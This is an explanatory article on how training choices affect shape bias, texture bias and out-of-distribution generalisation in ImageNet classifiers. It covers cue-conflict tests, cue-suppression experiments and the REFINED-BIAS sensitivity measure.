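# How training choices change shape bias, texture bias and out-of-distribution generalisation in image classifiers

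## Image classifiers, how they are trained, and the cues in a picture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled photographs. Nobody specifies which features identify a cat, so a network may come to rely on the outline, the fur, the colour, or the sofa on which cats tend to sit. Two networks with the same score on ordinary photographs may rely on different cues. Researchers call a leaning towards outlines shape bias and a leaning towards surface patterns texture bias. Both depend on how the network is trained, and both may affect how well it classifies pictures unlike those it was trained on.

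### ImageNet and its scores

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. By August 2014 the whole collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means the subset used in the yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected candidate images from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each image matched its category. The organisers also checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels.

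The class list is skewed towards dogs, with 120 breeds where an older benchmark had the single class "dog". Many breeds have similar outlines, so the coat is probably a very useful cue for telling them apart.

For every picture, the network outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes, usually as percentages that add up to 100. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share on which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Top-5 accuracy is used because each photograph has only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and Russakovsky and colleagues did not want to penalise a program for naming the apple first. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. All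 of these figures measure in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new photographs from the same kind of source as the training photographs.

### Two architectures

An image classifier's architecture determines which numbers it combines at each step. In a convolutional network (CNN), small grids of weights called filters slide across the image, with the same weights at every position, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer's filters run over those maps, so units in later layers respond to larger areas of the image. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard example, ResNet-50. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and then runs through 16 blocks of three layers each, while the maps shrink to 7 × 7 and grow in number to 2,048. The network then averages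 each map over its positions, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores. The paper's innovation was the shortcut, which adds each block's input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so the layers only have to learn a correction to x. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), but with them its error was lower (25.03% against 27.88%).

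The vision transformer uses self-attention instead of a CNN's sliding filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches (196 of them, for 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel image), turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a code for its position. Self-attention layers then update each patch's numbers with a weighted mix of all the other patches' numbers. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas in a CNN information spreads from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer also has less inductive bias (a built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others) than a CNN, so it has to learn almost everything about which patches are neighbours from data. When trained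 on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. After training on larger collections of 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat the best CNNs, and the top model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet.

### The training recipe

Training starts from random weights. It runs a small batch of images through the network, computes a penalty (the loss) for wrong or unsure answers, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through all the images is an epoch. The training recipe is everything the experimenter chooses apart from the architecture: the data, the augmentation (random alterations to the images), the objective that defines the loss, the schedule, and the regularisation, which discourages the network from simply memorising its examples.

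Any of these can change while the architecture stays the same. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained an unmodified ResNet-50 with three new recipes. The table compares the original recipe with the longest of the three.

| Part of the recipe | Original, 2015 | Revised, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Augmentation | Random rescaling and crops, mirror images, colour shifts | Random crops, mirror images, RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix |
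| Objective | Cross-entropy (one right class) | Binary cross-entropy (yes or no for each class) |
| Schedule | 90 epochs, batches of 256 | 600 epochs, batches of 2,048 |
| Regularisation | Weight decay | Weight decay, label smoothing, stochastic depth, repeated augmentation |
| Top-1 accuracy | 75.3% | 80.4% |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions to an image, Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero, and label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Stochastic depth skips random layers during training, and repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of the same image in one batch.

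A gain of five points is too large to be luck, because accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points when Wightman and colleagues repeated their 300-epoch version with 100 different random seeds. They also changed how much of each test image the network receives, so a little of the gain may come from testing rather than training. They warn that the best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so even a comparison of two architectures under an identical recipe may favour one of them.

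Many networks are trained twice, first on a large general collection (pretraining) and then on the task of interest. In fine-tuning, the experimenter replaces the last layer with one that has an output for each new class and continues training, usually updating all the weights. In linear probing, the pretrained weights stay frozen and only the new last layer is fitted. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used fine-tuning for their main results and a linear fit on frozen features as a quick check. The choice affects what one can conclude about cues, because fine-tuning may overwrite tendencies learned in pretraining. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, but fitting the new layer determines which of them count towards the answer, so a probed network's behaviour partly reflects the images used to fit the probe.

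### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, open with a picture of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. They made it by style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. A standard ResNet-50 gives the original cat photograph 71.1% for "tabby cat" and a patch of elephant skin 81.4% for "Indian elephant". People still see a cat in the combined picture, but the network's top answer is "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers is a cat.

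A cue is any kind of information in an image that can indicate the class, and the picture holds several. Shape is the set of contours, which includes the silhouette and inner lines such as the jaw and the rims of the eyes. It can be global (the whole outline and the arrangement of its parts) or local (such as the short contour at the tip of one ear).

Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region. A square cut from the animal's flank has about the same mix of wrinkles as one cut from its back. Whether something counts as texture also depends on scale. A single bottle has a shape, but Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture because any part of it resembles any other.

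The skin in the cat picture is grey as well as wrinkled, so colour might also contribute to the answer "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues have some evidence that colour isn't necessary. They converted 160 photographs of objects to greyscale, and both people and networks recognised them as accurately as before. But they had picked photographs that all four of their networks already classified correctly, which made the test easy, and a network that can do without colour may still use it when it is present.

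### Spatial frequency

An image can also be divided by spatial frequency, and this division doesn't match the one between shape and texture. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, each a smooth wave of light and dark with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit into a given distance. If the picture is 224 pixels wide and the wrinkles repeat every 4 pixels, their frequency is 56 cycles per image. The cat's body, a dark mass on a lighter background, is mostly made up of waves with only a few cycles per image. Blurring is a low-pass filter, which removes the high frequencies and keeps the low ones. A high-pass filter does the reverse.

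Texture and high frequency overlap, but they are different properties. Frequency describes how finely brightness varies, while texture is a pattern that stays similar from place to place. People often treat them as the same because blurring a picture of a cat with elephant skin, which removes the high frequencies, erases the skin and leaves a cat-shaped smudge. But a sharp outline also needs high frequencies, and a high-pass filter leaves something like a line drawing of the cat. Textures can also be coarse. The large patches on a giraffe change slowly from light to dark, and so does a wall of bottles seen close up. Randomly shifting the waves that make up the picture, while keeping each at its original strength, destroys the cat's outline without changing how much of each frequency is present.

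An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also suggests that shape is not simply the low frequencies in an image. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made it rely far more on shape. It then withstood almost every distortion better than the standard network, but blur hurt it more. A network that relied on low frequencies should have handled blur best. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that blur did more harm because the paintings contain an excess of high frequencies.

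### Outlines or surfaces

For years the usual account of a CNN was that early layers respond to edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers combine parts into objects. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. Images made to visualise the later layers supported it, since they often show object parts. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and Santoro (2017) also found that ImageNet-trained models which learn a new category from one example group objects by shape rather than colour. They did not test shape against texture, such as the elephant skin. They also found that the strength of the shape preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, even though their accuracy was nearly equal, which was an early sign that equally accurate networks can rely on different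 cues.

The rival account, the texture hypothesis, holds that surface patterns matter more to a CNN than global shape. Networks still classify photographs whose global layout has been scrambled into texture, and they do badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the surface. A simple classifier given only a summary of which patterns occur together, with no record of where, scores almost as well on ImageNet as the full network. Networks restricted to small patches also score surprisingly well. Most of this shows that texture is enough for ImageNet, but not that an ordinary network, free to use either cue, relies on texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks may also fail on sketches because sketches look unlike anything in the training photographs, and networks tend to do badly on any large change of that kind. They therefore made many pictures like the elephant-skinned cat,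 which CNNs mostly classified by texture and people by shape.

The human half of that result was no surprise to psychologists. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name, "dax", and asked which other objects had the same name. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the original dax as blue, wooden, U-shaped and about two inches across. The other objects differed from it in size, material or shape. From about the age of two, children gave the name to objects of the same shape, rather than the same size or material. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of such work in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They acknowledge that the first experiment was small and statistically weak by present standards, but judge the effect robust. The effect is more closely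 related to a child's vocabulary than to age.

The parallel between shape bias in children and in image classifiers is loose. Kucker and colleagues note that children and adults rely on shape more when they extend a new name than when they deal with a familiar category, and a classifier's categories are all familiar. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) uses a test closer to the one given to children, with an unfamiliar object, one match in shape and one in texture. This test may give different results from asking a network to name a cat with elephant skin.

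The title of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues also claims that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". This raises two questions. The first is how each training choice, from the data to the objective, affects the cues that a network uses. The second is whether using one cue rather than another determines out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, or whether the two merely tend to change together when the training changes. OOD generalisation is the correct classification of known classes in images that differ systematically from the training images.

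## Shape bias as a preference between conflicting cues

Before combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks could name objects with one cue removed. They used the same 160 colour photographs as in their greyscale test. These show single objects on white backgrounds, with ten photographs for each of 16 categories of animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, elephant), vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car, truck) and household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife, oven). They turned each photograph into a solid black silhouette and, with an edge-detection program, into a line drawing. Another 48 pictures, three per category, showed only texture. People and four ImageNet-trained CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) named almost all the photographs and textures correctly. The networks did much worse than people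 on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings.

Networks may struggle with these pictures because the pictures look unfamiliar, as sketches do, rather than because networks need texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore needed pictures that still resembled photographs statistically, but whose shape and texture indicated different classes.

### How the test works

Style transfer produced these cue-conflict images by combining an object photograph (the "content") with a texture picture (the "style"). The algorithm adjusts an image over many rounds, guided by the responses of an already trained CNN. The aim is to preserve the CNN's responses to the object's layout while matching the combinations of patterns that occur together in the texture picture.

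The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, or 1,280 in total. One person can get through them in a 47-minute session. In 80 of the images, the shape and texture categories are the same (for example, a bicycle with bicycle texture). These images contain no conflict, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis, leaving 1,200.

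Ten people took the main version of the test. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the picture, then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The picture's duration is listed as 300 milliseconds in the paper's main text and 200 in its appendix, but only the shorter time fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds. The noise pattern limits the brain's feedback processing, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that pass each image through their layers only once.

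The networks saw the same images, but they score 1,000 ImageNet classes, while people chose among 16 categories because nobody could choose among 1,000 icons in a second and a half. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which uses the same 16 categories, describes how to convert the class scores into category scores. The categories cover 227 of the classes, and the conversion ignores the other 773. Each category's score is the average probability of its classes, so "elephant" averages "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". The category with the highest score is the network's answer. Retraining the last layer with 16 outputs would also have worked, but it would have changed the networks being tested. In ShuffleNet, a small network, that layer holds more than half of the weights.

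When people gave either the shape or the texture category, they gave the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks gave the texture more often than the shape. Their share of shape answers was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### What the score leaves out

These percentages are shape-bias scores, and the formula is short:

shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches)

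A model counts as shape-biased if its score is above 50% and texture-biased if its score is below 50%. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their ResNet-50's answer matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

The network assigned the remaining 39.9% of the images to neither the shape category nor the texture category, so the formula discards them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for people to recognise too.

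Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a network that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network with 80% shape matches and 20% texture matches, though the second network matches each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can therefore rise without any improvement in recognising shapes, if the network becomes worse at recognising textures.

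### Why a standard ResNet-50 has several scores

Published shape-bias values for "a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet" differ by a few percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues report 22.1%, Hermann and colleagues report 19.5%, and Wolff and Wolff (2022) report 21.4% in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) lists 22.3% for one version and 23.1% for another from timm, a public library of trained networks.

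Most of this spread probably comes from differences in weights between networks with the same architecture. Hermann and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50, with batches of 4,096 images. When they tested the pretrained version from torchvision, another public library, they got 22.1%, the same value that Geirhos and colleagues report. Scores for older networks vary far more. The original AlexNet and VGG-16 scores come from versions in the software package Caffe. Geirhos and colleagues later tested PyTorch versions, and AlexNet's score fell from 42.9% to 25.3% and VGG-16's from 17.2% to 9.2%.

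Scoring can differ as well. Hermann and colleagues add up the probabilities within a category instead of averaging them. Suppose "dog" covers 100 breeds and "elephant" covers two classes, and a network gives 60% to one breed and 2% to "Indian elephant". Adding gives dog 60% and elephant 2%. Averaging gives dog 0.6% and elephant 1%, so the answer changes to elephant. For ResNet-50 this choice seems to make little difference overall, given the matching 22.1%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes the ratio separately for each category and reports the median, which reduces the influence of extreme categories. A difference of two or three points between papers is therefore very weak evidence about the networks' training.

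### Texture in the background

The images themselves have a much larger effect. Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat, while the cat's shape occupies only part of the image. Wolff and Wolff tested how much this matters by editing the backgrounds of the original images and running the torchvision ResNet-50 on the results. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures by multiplication.

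| Version of the images | Shape bias | Matches shape | Matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The same network scores from strongly texture-biased to strongly shape-biased across the rows. The last row is also a real example of the problem with ratios. Shrinking the object from full size to 25% raises the shape bias by 23 points, even though the network names only 38% of images by shape, down from 44%.

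Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of size geometrically. As an object grows, the area that carries its texture grows faster than the length of its outline. They also trained small networks from scratch on artificial images in which each class combined two simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. When the features conflicted, the networks favoured the one that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed this preference, and Wolff and Wolff found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. Plain figures on a black background differ greatly from photographs, but the result agrees with what happens when the background changes.

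*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture consistently and substantially increased shape bias across 86 networks, so the effect is not limited to ResNet-50. Training on stylised images raised shape bias on the ordinary test about as much as removing the background texture did for standard networks. Such training may therefore work partly by changing how networks respond to texture around the object.

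*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* reaches a similar result without having the networks classify the images. Each trial has three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The network's choice is the match whose activations in the layer before the output are closer to the anchor's, so every trial counts as either a shape or a texture choice. On the original images, the standard ResNet-50 was only 2% shape-biased. As the background faded to white, shape bias rose for every network, to just over half for ResNet-50 and to 70–80% for the vision transformers. Classifying the images under the original rules produced a very similar pattern.

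This version of the test needs careful interpretation because even an untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, was clearly shape-biased. Pictures with the same outline in the same place share many pixels, and that alone could make a network treat them as similar. Moving the objects to random positions removed the overlap, and the networks still chose shape more often than not, though less uniformly. In the version closest to the tests on children, which used unfamiliar shapes and textures, shape bias was lower than with the familiar objects.

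A white background removes the background texture but also gives the object a crisp outline, which strengthens the shape cue, so it would be a mistake to treat the score on white as the true one. The landscape row in the table supports this, because the texture is gone from that background too, yet the network names the shape less often. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control with textures cut to the shape of a silhouette on white, and found that the networks' texture bias was weaker. They considered these results much harder to interpret because the images don't separate shape and texture cleanly.

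The texture covering the background undermines the claim that a CNN is texture-biased in an absolute sense, since the result depends on how much of each cue the picture contains. It does not as easily explain the difference between people and networks, because people saw the same pictures and still chose the shape.

### What style transfer carries over

The texture cue in each image also contains more than texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer also copies the texture picture's colours and fragments of its contours. A picture of a boat in chair texture, for example, contains recognisable bits of chair. If a network classifies this image as a chair, it may have used the colour or a local shape. The man-made categories are especially prone to this problem because their "textures" consist of many small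 objects.

Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage in the results of many networks. If the shape half of the images represents shape well, the categories that networks classify most accurately there should also be the ones they classify most accurately as silhouettes and edge drawings. The category ranking agreed mainly with the one for edge drawings and hardly matched the one for silhouettes, so the shape half seems to test local contours more than the overall outline. The ranking for the texture half also showed some correlation with those for silhouettes and edge drawings, although it should have been unrelated to both. Hermann and colleagues add that style transfer relies on a CNN trained on ImageNet, so the test images aren't independent of the kind of network being tested.

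Geirhos and colleagues replaced every object or texture picture that any of the four networks misclassified, so a network's failure to name a shape cannot come from a poor source photograph. But they did this before style transfer, so it doesn't guarantee that both cues survive the transfer. In one example from Kim and colleagues, elephant texture obscures a keyboard's shape so much that the keyboard is unrecognisable.

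People have particular trouble with the textures. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten participants to ignore the shapes and report the texture, but these participants still mostly chose the shape. They conclude that people find it extremely difficult to disregard shape. Hermann and colleagues found in the same data that these participants named the texture correctly on only 14.2% of trials, against 6.25% for guessing, and they treat this as a limitation of the images. Kim and colleagues measured how much people agree about what they see in the cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

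Both readings may be partly right. People recognised the texture pictures almost perfectly when these were shown alone, so either the style transfer damages the textures or the competing shape makes them harder to recognise. If people can barely make out the textures, the 95.9% figure partly measures how legible the two cues are, and it probably overstates how strongly people would prefer shape if both cues were equally clear.

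### Icons and labels

The response screen may also have inflated the human score. Its 16 icons were silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that unsure participants picked the icon whose outline resembled something in the picture. The instructions were neutral, asking participants to click on the category they saw and telling them "There is no right or wrong answer". Another group, instructed to go by shape, gave almost the same answers. The experimenters didn't ask the neutral group for shape, but the outlines on the screen could still have influenced their choices. In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues used written category names and a "not clear" button. Their photographs had one cue suppressed and no conflict between cues, so the results don't show how much the icons added to the 95.9%. The networks never saw the icons, so their scores are unaffected.

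The short list of categories, by contrast, does affect the networks. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose three highest-scoring classes for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog. "Rabbit" isn't on the list, so the test records "cat", which counts as a shape match if the picture has a cat's shape. With the short list, the ImageNet-trained CNNs in their study matched the shape on 20% of the images and the texture on 30%, on average. With all 1,000 classes available, the figures were 4% and 21%. These averages give a shape bias of 40% with the short list and 16% with the full one. The restriction therefore raises the networks' measured shape bias, while the textured background lowers it.

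The restriction also gives people and networks the same choice, which is a reason to use it. The pre-screening ensured that the networks could name the sources correctly, but it doesn't show which classes they would pick for a mixture if they could pick any.

Burgert and colleagues also question whether a test should set cues against each other. A network may follow a cue because it is conspicuous in the test image, even if it could classify ordinary photographs without that cue, and it may depend heavily on the cue it doesn't follow. The test also has no answer that would indicate reliance on colour. Burgert and colleagues therefore measure how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is suppressed, while Kim and colleagues measure how well it recognises each cue alone.

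## Reliance on a cue and sensitivity to a cue

On cue-conflict images, a standard ResNet-50 usually predicts the class of the texture. This preference doesn't imply that the network depends on texture in ordinary photographs, that it recognises textures better than shapes, or that it has no information about shape. Each claim needs its own test. Cue reliance is how much accuracy a network loses when an experimenter suppresses one cue and largely keeps the others. Cue sensitivity is how highly the network ranks the correct class when an image contains only that cue. A network encodes a cue if an experimenter can read the cue from the activity of its hidden layers (the layers between the image and the class scores), whether or not the cue affects the prediction.

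The table gives one result of each kind for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The preference and sensitivity figures come from Kim and colleagues, the reliance figures from Burgert and colleagues, and the encoding figures from Hermann and colleagues. The three groups used copies of the network with slightly different training, but this is unlikely to explain such large contrasts.

| Notion | Measurement | Shape | Texture |
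|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Share of matching answers on cue-conflict images | 22% | 78% |
| Reliance | Accuracy kept after suppression of the cue | 28% (local shape) | 80% |
| Sensitivity | Average reciprocal rank with one cue only | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Encoding | Accuracy of a simple classifier reading a hidden layer | 66% | 81% |

When texture and shape conflict, the network follows texture much more often than shape, yet removing local shape reduces its accuracy far more than removing texture does. Both results can hold because the cues in an ordinary photograph agree, so a photograph of an elephant has both the outline and the skin of an elephant. A network may follow the skin when the two conflict and still recognise the animal by its outline once the skin is smooth.

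### Accuracy without a cue

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They suppressed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide, which may still contain a whole head or wheel, so they treat this shuffle as suppressing global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives pieces about 37 pixels wide and breaks up the parts as well, so they treat it as suppressing local shape. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives most weight to neighbours of a similar colour. For example, the filter smooths a cat's fur but keeps the edge between the cat and a sofa behind it. They suppressed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

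Twenty people took the same test. Each person saw a given photograph in only one of its five versions, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture by remembering the original. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
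|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the gap between 28% and 62% comes from training. The modern recipe is the 600-epoch one from *ResNet strikes back*. But a modern recipe is not always enough. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, despite strong augmentation and 300 million extra training images.

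Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the basic ResNet-50's figure without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than the table suggests, because shape was suppressed more than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by fine brightness variation and shape by edge structure. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape measure. So the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when about half the texture was gone, and 72% when more than four-fifths of the shape was gone. Nobody knows how much it would lose if both cues were suppressed equally. The texture measure also responds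 mainly to fine detail, so a coarse texture such as a giraffe's patches could survive the filter almost intact. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue rather than remove it.

The 6 × 6 shuffle also scrambles the overall layout, even more than the 3 × 3 shuffle does, and it cuts through any texture whose repeating unit is wider than a piece, such as a wall of bottles seen close up. The 28% therefore reflects the loss of overall layout and some texture as well as local shape.

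The choice of photographs also affects the result. Burgert and colleagues mostly used those that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence, and a network can probably still classify such images correctly after losing a cue. Using sixteen broad categories also makes texture less necessary, since the network only has to recognise a dog, not its breed. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore matters considerably more than the 80% suggests. Removing local shape still reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, stone wall and spider's web.

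Shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges to the picture, which could itself lower accuracy. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled photograph. On a 4 × 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 55% with real shuffling, so the seams explain less than half of its loss. The modern ResNet-50 kept 87% with the seams and 84% with shuffling, so the seams could explain most of its loss. However, the seams also interrupt some contours, so they remove a little shape information themselves.

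The modern recipe may also have prepared the network for this particular test, because it includes CutMix, which creates training images with seams and fragments. Burgert and colleagues mention that such similarities between training and test images may affect their results for pretrained networks. Familiarity with seams can't be the full explanation, because on an 8 × 8 grid the two ResNet-50s handled the seams alone about equally well (55% and 54%), while under real shuffling the modern one kept 34% and the basic one 7%. But the modern network may have learned to recognise objects from fragments, which would help it with shuffled pictures. The jump from 28% to 62% is good evidence that training changes how a network handles broken shapes, but it's less clear that training has made the network depend less on local shape in intact photographs.

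Burgert and colleagues also tested networks that they had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other photographs, this time suppressing two cues at once. These networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. The order changed for other kinds of images. Suppressing texture hurt ResNet-50s trained from scratch on aerial and satellite images much more than it hurt networks trained on photographs, which makes sense for classes such as farmland. On medical images the networks depended more on colour, though this varied between collections. The architecture and basic augmentation were the same throughout, so the differences come mainly from the images and their classes.

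### Recognition from a single cue

When texture is suppressed, a network may lose little accuracy because it recognises texture poorly, or because it recognises both shape and texture well and can classify images using either one. Suppressing a cue doesn't distinguish these cases, so Kim and colleagues' test, REFINED-BIAS, shows networks one cue at a time.

The test has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 ImageNet categories. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape and supply the shape images. The other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, have a distinctive surface and supply the texture images. To make a shape image, Kim and colleagues isolated the object with a segmentation program, blurred its interior to remove the texture, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the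 object, away from its boundary, and rearranged them into a continuous surface. They then removed by hand any images that failed to show the intended cue, though the main analyses gave similar results without this step.

The network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each image, and the score depends on the position of the correct one:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

N is the number of shape images and r is the rank of the correct class for each image. If "hourglass" comes first for a drawing of an hourglass, the image contributes 1. Second place contributes 0.5, and hundredth place contributes 0.01. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Kim and colleagues also compute a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

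People can read these images well. In one study, 66 participants correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while a separate group of 22 correctly named 78% and 42% on the cue-conflict images. Agreement between participants (Fleiss' kappa) was also much higher in the first group, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Both groups saw three example photographs of each category beforehand, which probably helped them.

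Kim and colleagues then tested 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The table gives the range of scores for each training strategy, with the shape bias of the same networks on cue-conflict images in the last column.

| Training strategy | Networks | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Mixed augmentation (blended, cut or masked images) | 8 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.60–0.74 | 19–22% |
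| Texture distortion (noise and added patterns) | 5 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.52–0.60 | 27–36% |
| Shape augmentation (stylised or cue-conflict images) | 3 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.51–0.55 | 23–37% |
| Contrastive learning (self-supervised) | 3 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.43–0.53 | 16–31% |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.50–0.55 | 27–74% |

All eight networks in the mixed-augmentation row recognise shapes far better than the baseline, and textures better too, yet their shape bias is slightly lower than the baseline's. This row is the clearest example of how someone who looks only at shape bias, which is a ratio, can miss an improvement in shape recognition.

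The three networks trained with contrastive learning have a higher shape preference than the baseline. In two of them, this is mostly because texture sensitivity fell by about 0.13, while shape sensitivity rose by only 0.02 to 0.05.

The rows do not cleanly separate the strategies. Kim and colleagues describe each network as the baseline plus one strategy, but the mixed-augmentation networks also differ from one another in loss function, optimiser, regularisation and training length (100 to 800 epochs). The one trained for 100 epochs still reached a shape sensitivity of 0.74, so long training is not the main reason for the gain.

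Kim and colleagues' validation of the test is also partly circular. They decided in advance that four of the strategies should raise shape preference and that adversarial training should leave it unchanged. REFINED-BIAS reproduced all five expectations and the cue-conflict images did not, which they count in favour of REFINED-BIAS. But such a test should be used to determine whether adversarial training makes a network use shape more, and if the expectation is wrong, matching it is a fault in the test. Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis with categories that have no distinctive shape or texture. None of the four expected shifts was then statistically significant, but adversarial training did have a significant effect. They reasonably conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories, but this also means that the findings may not extend to the many ImageNet classes that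 are less distinctive.

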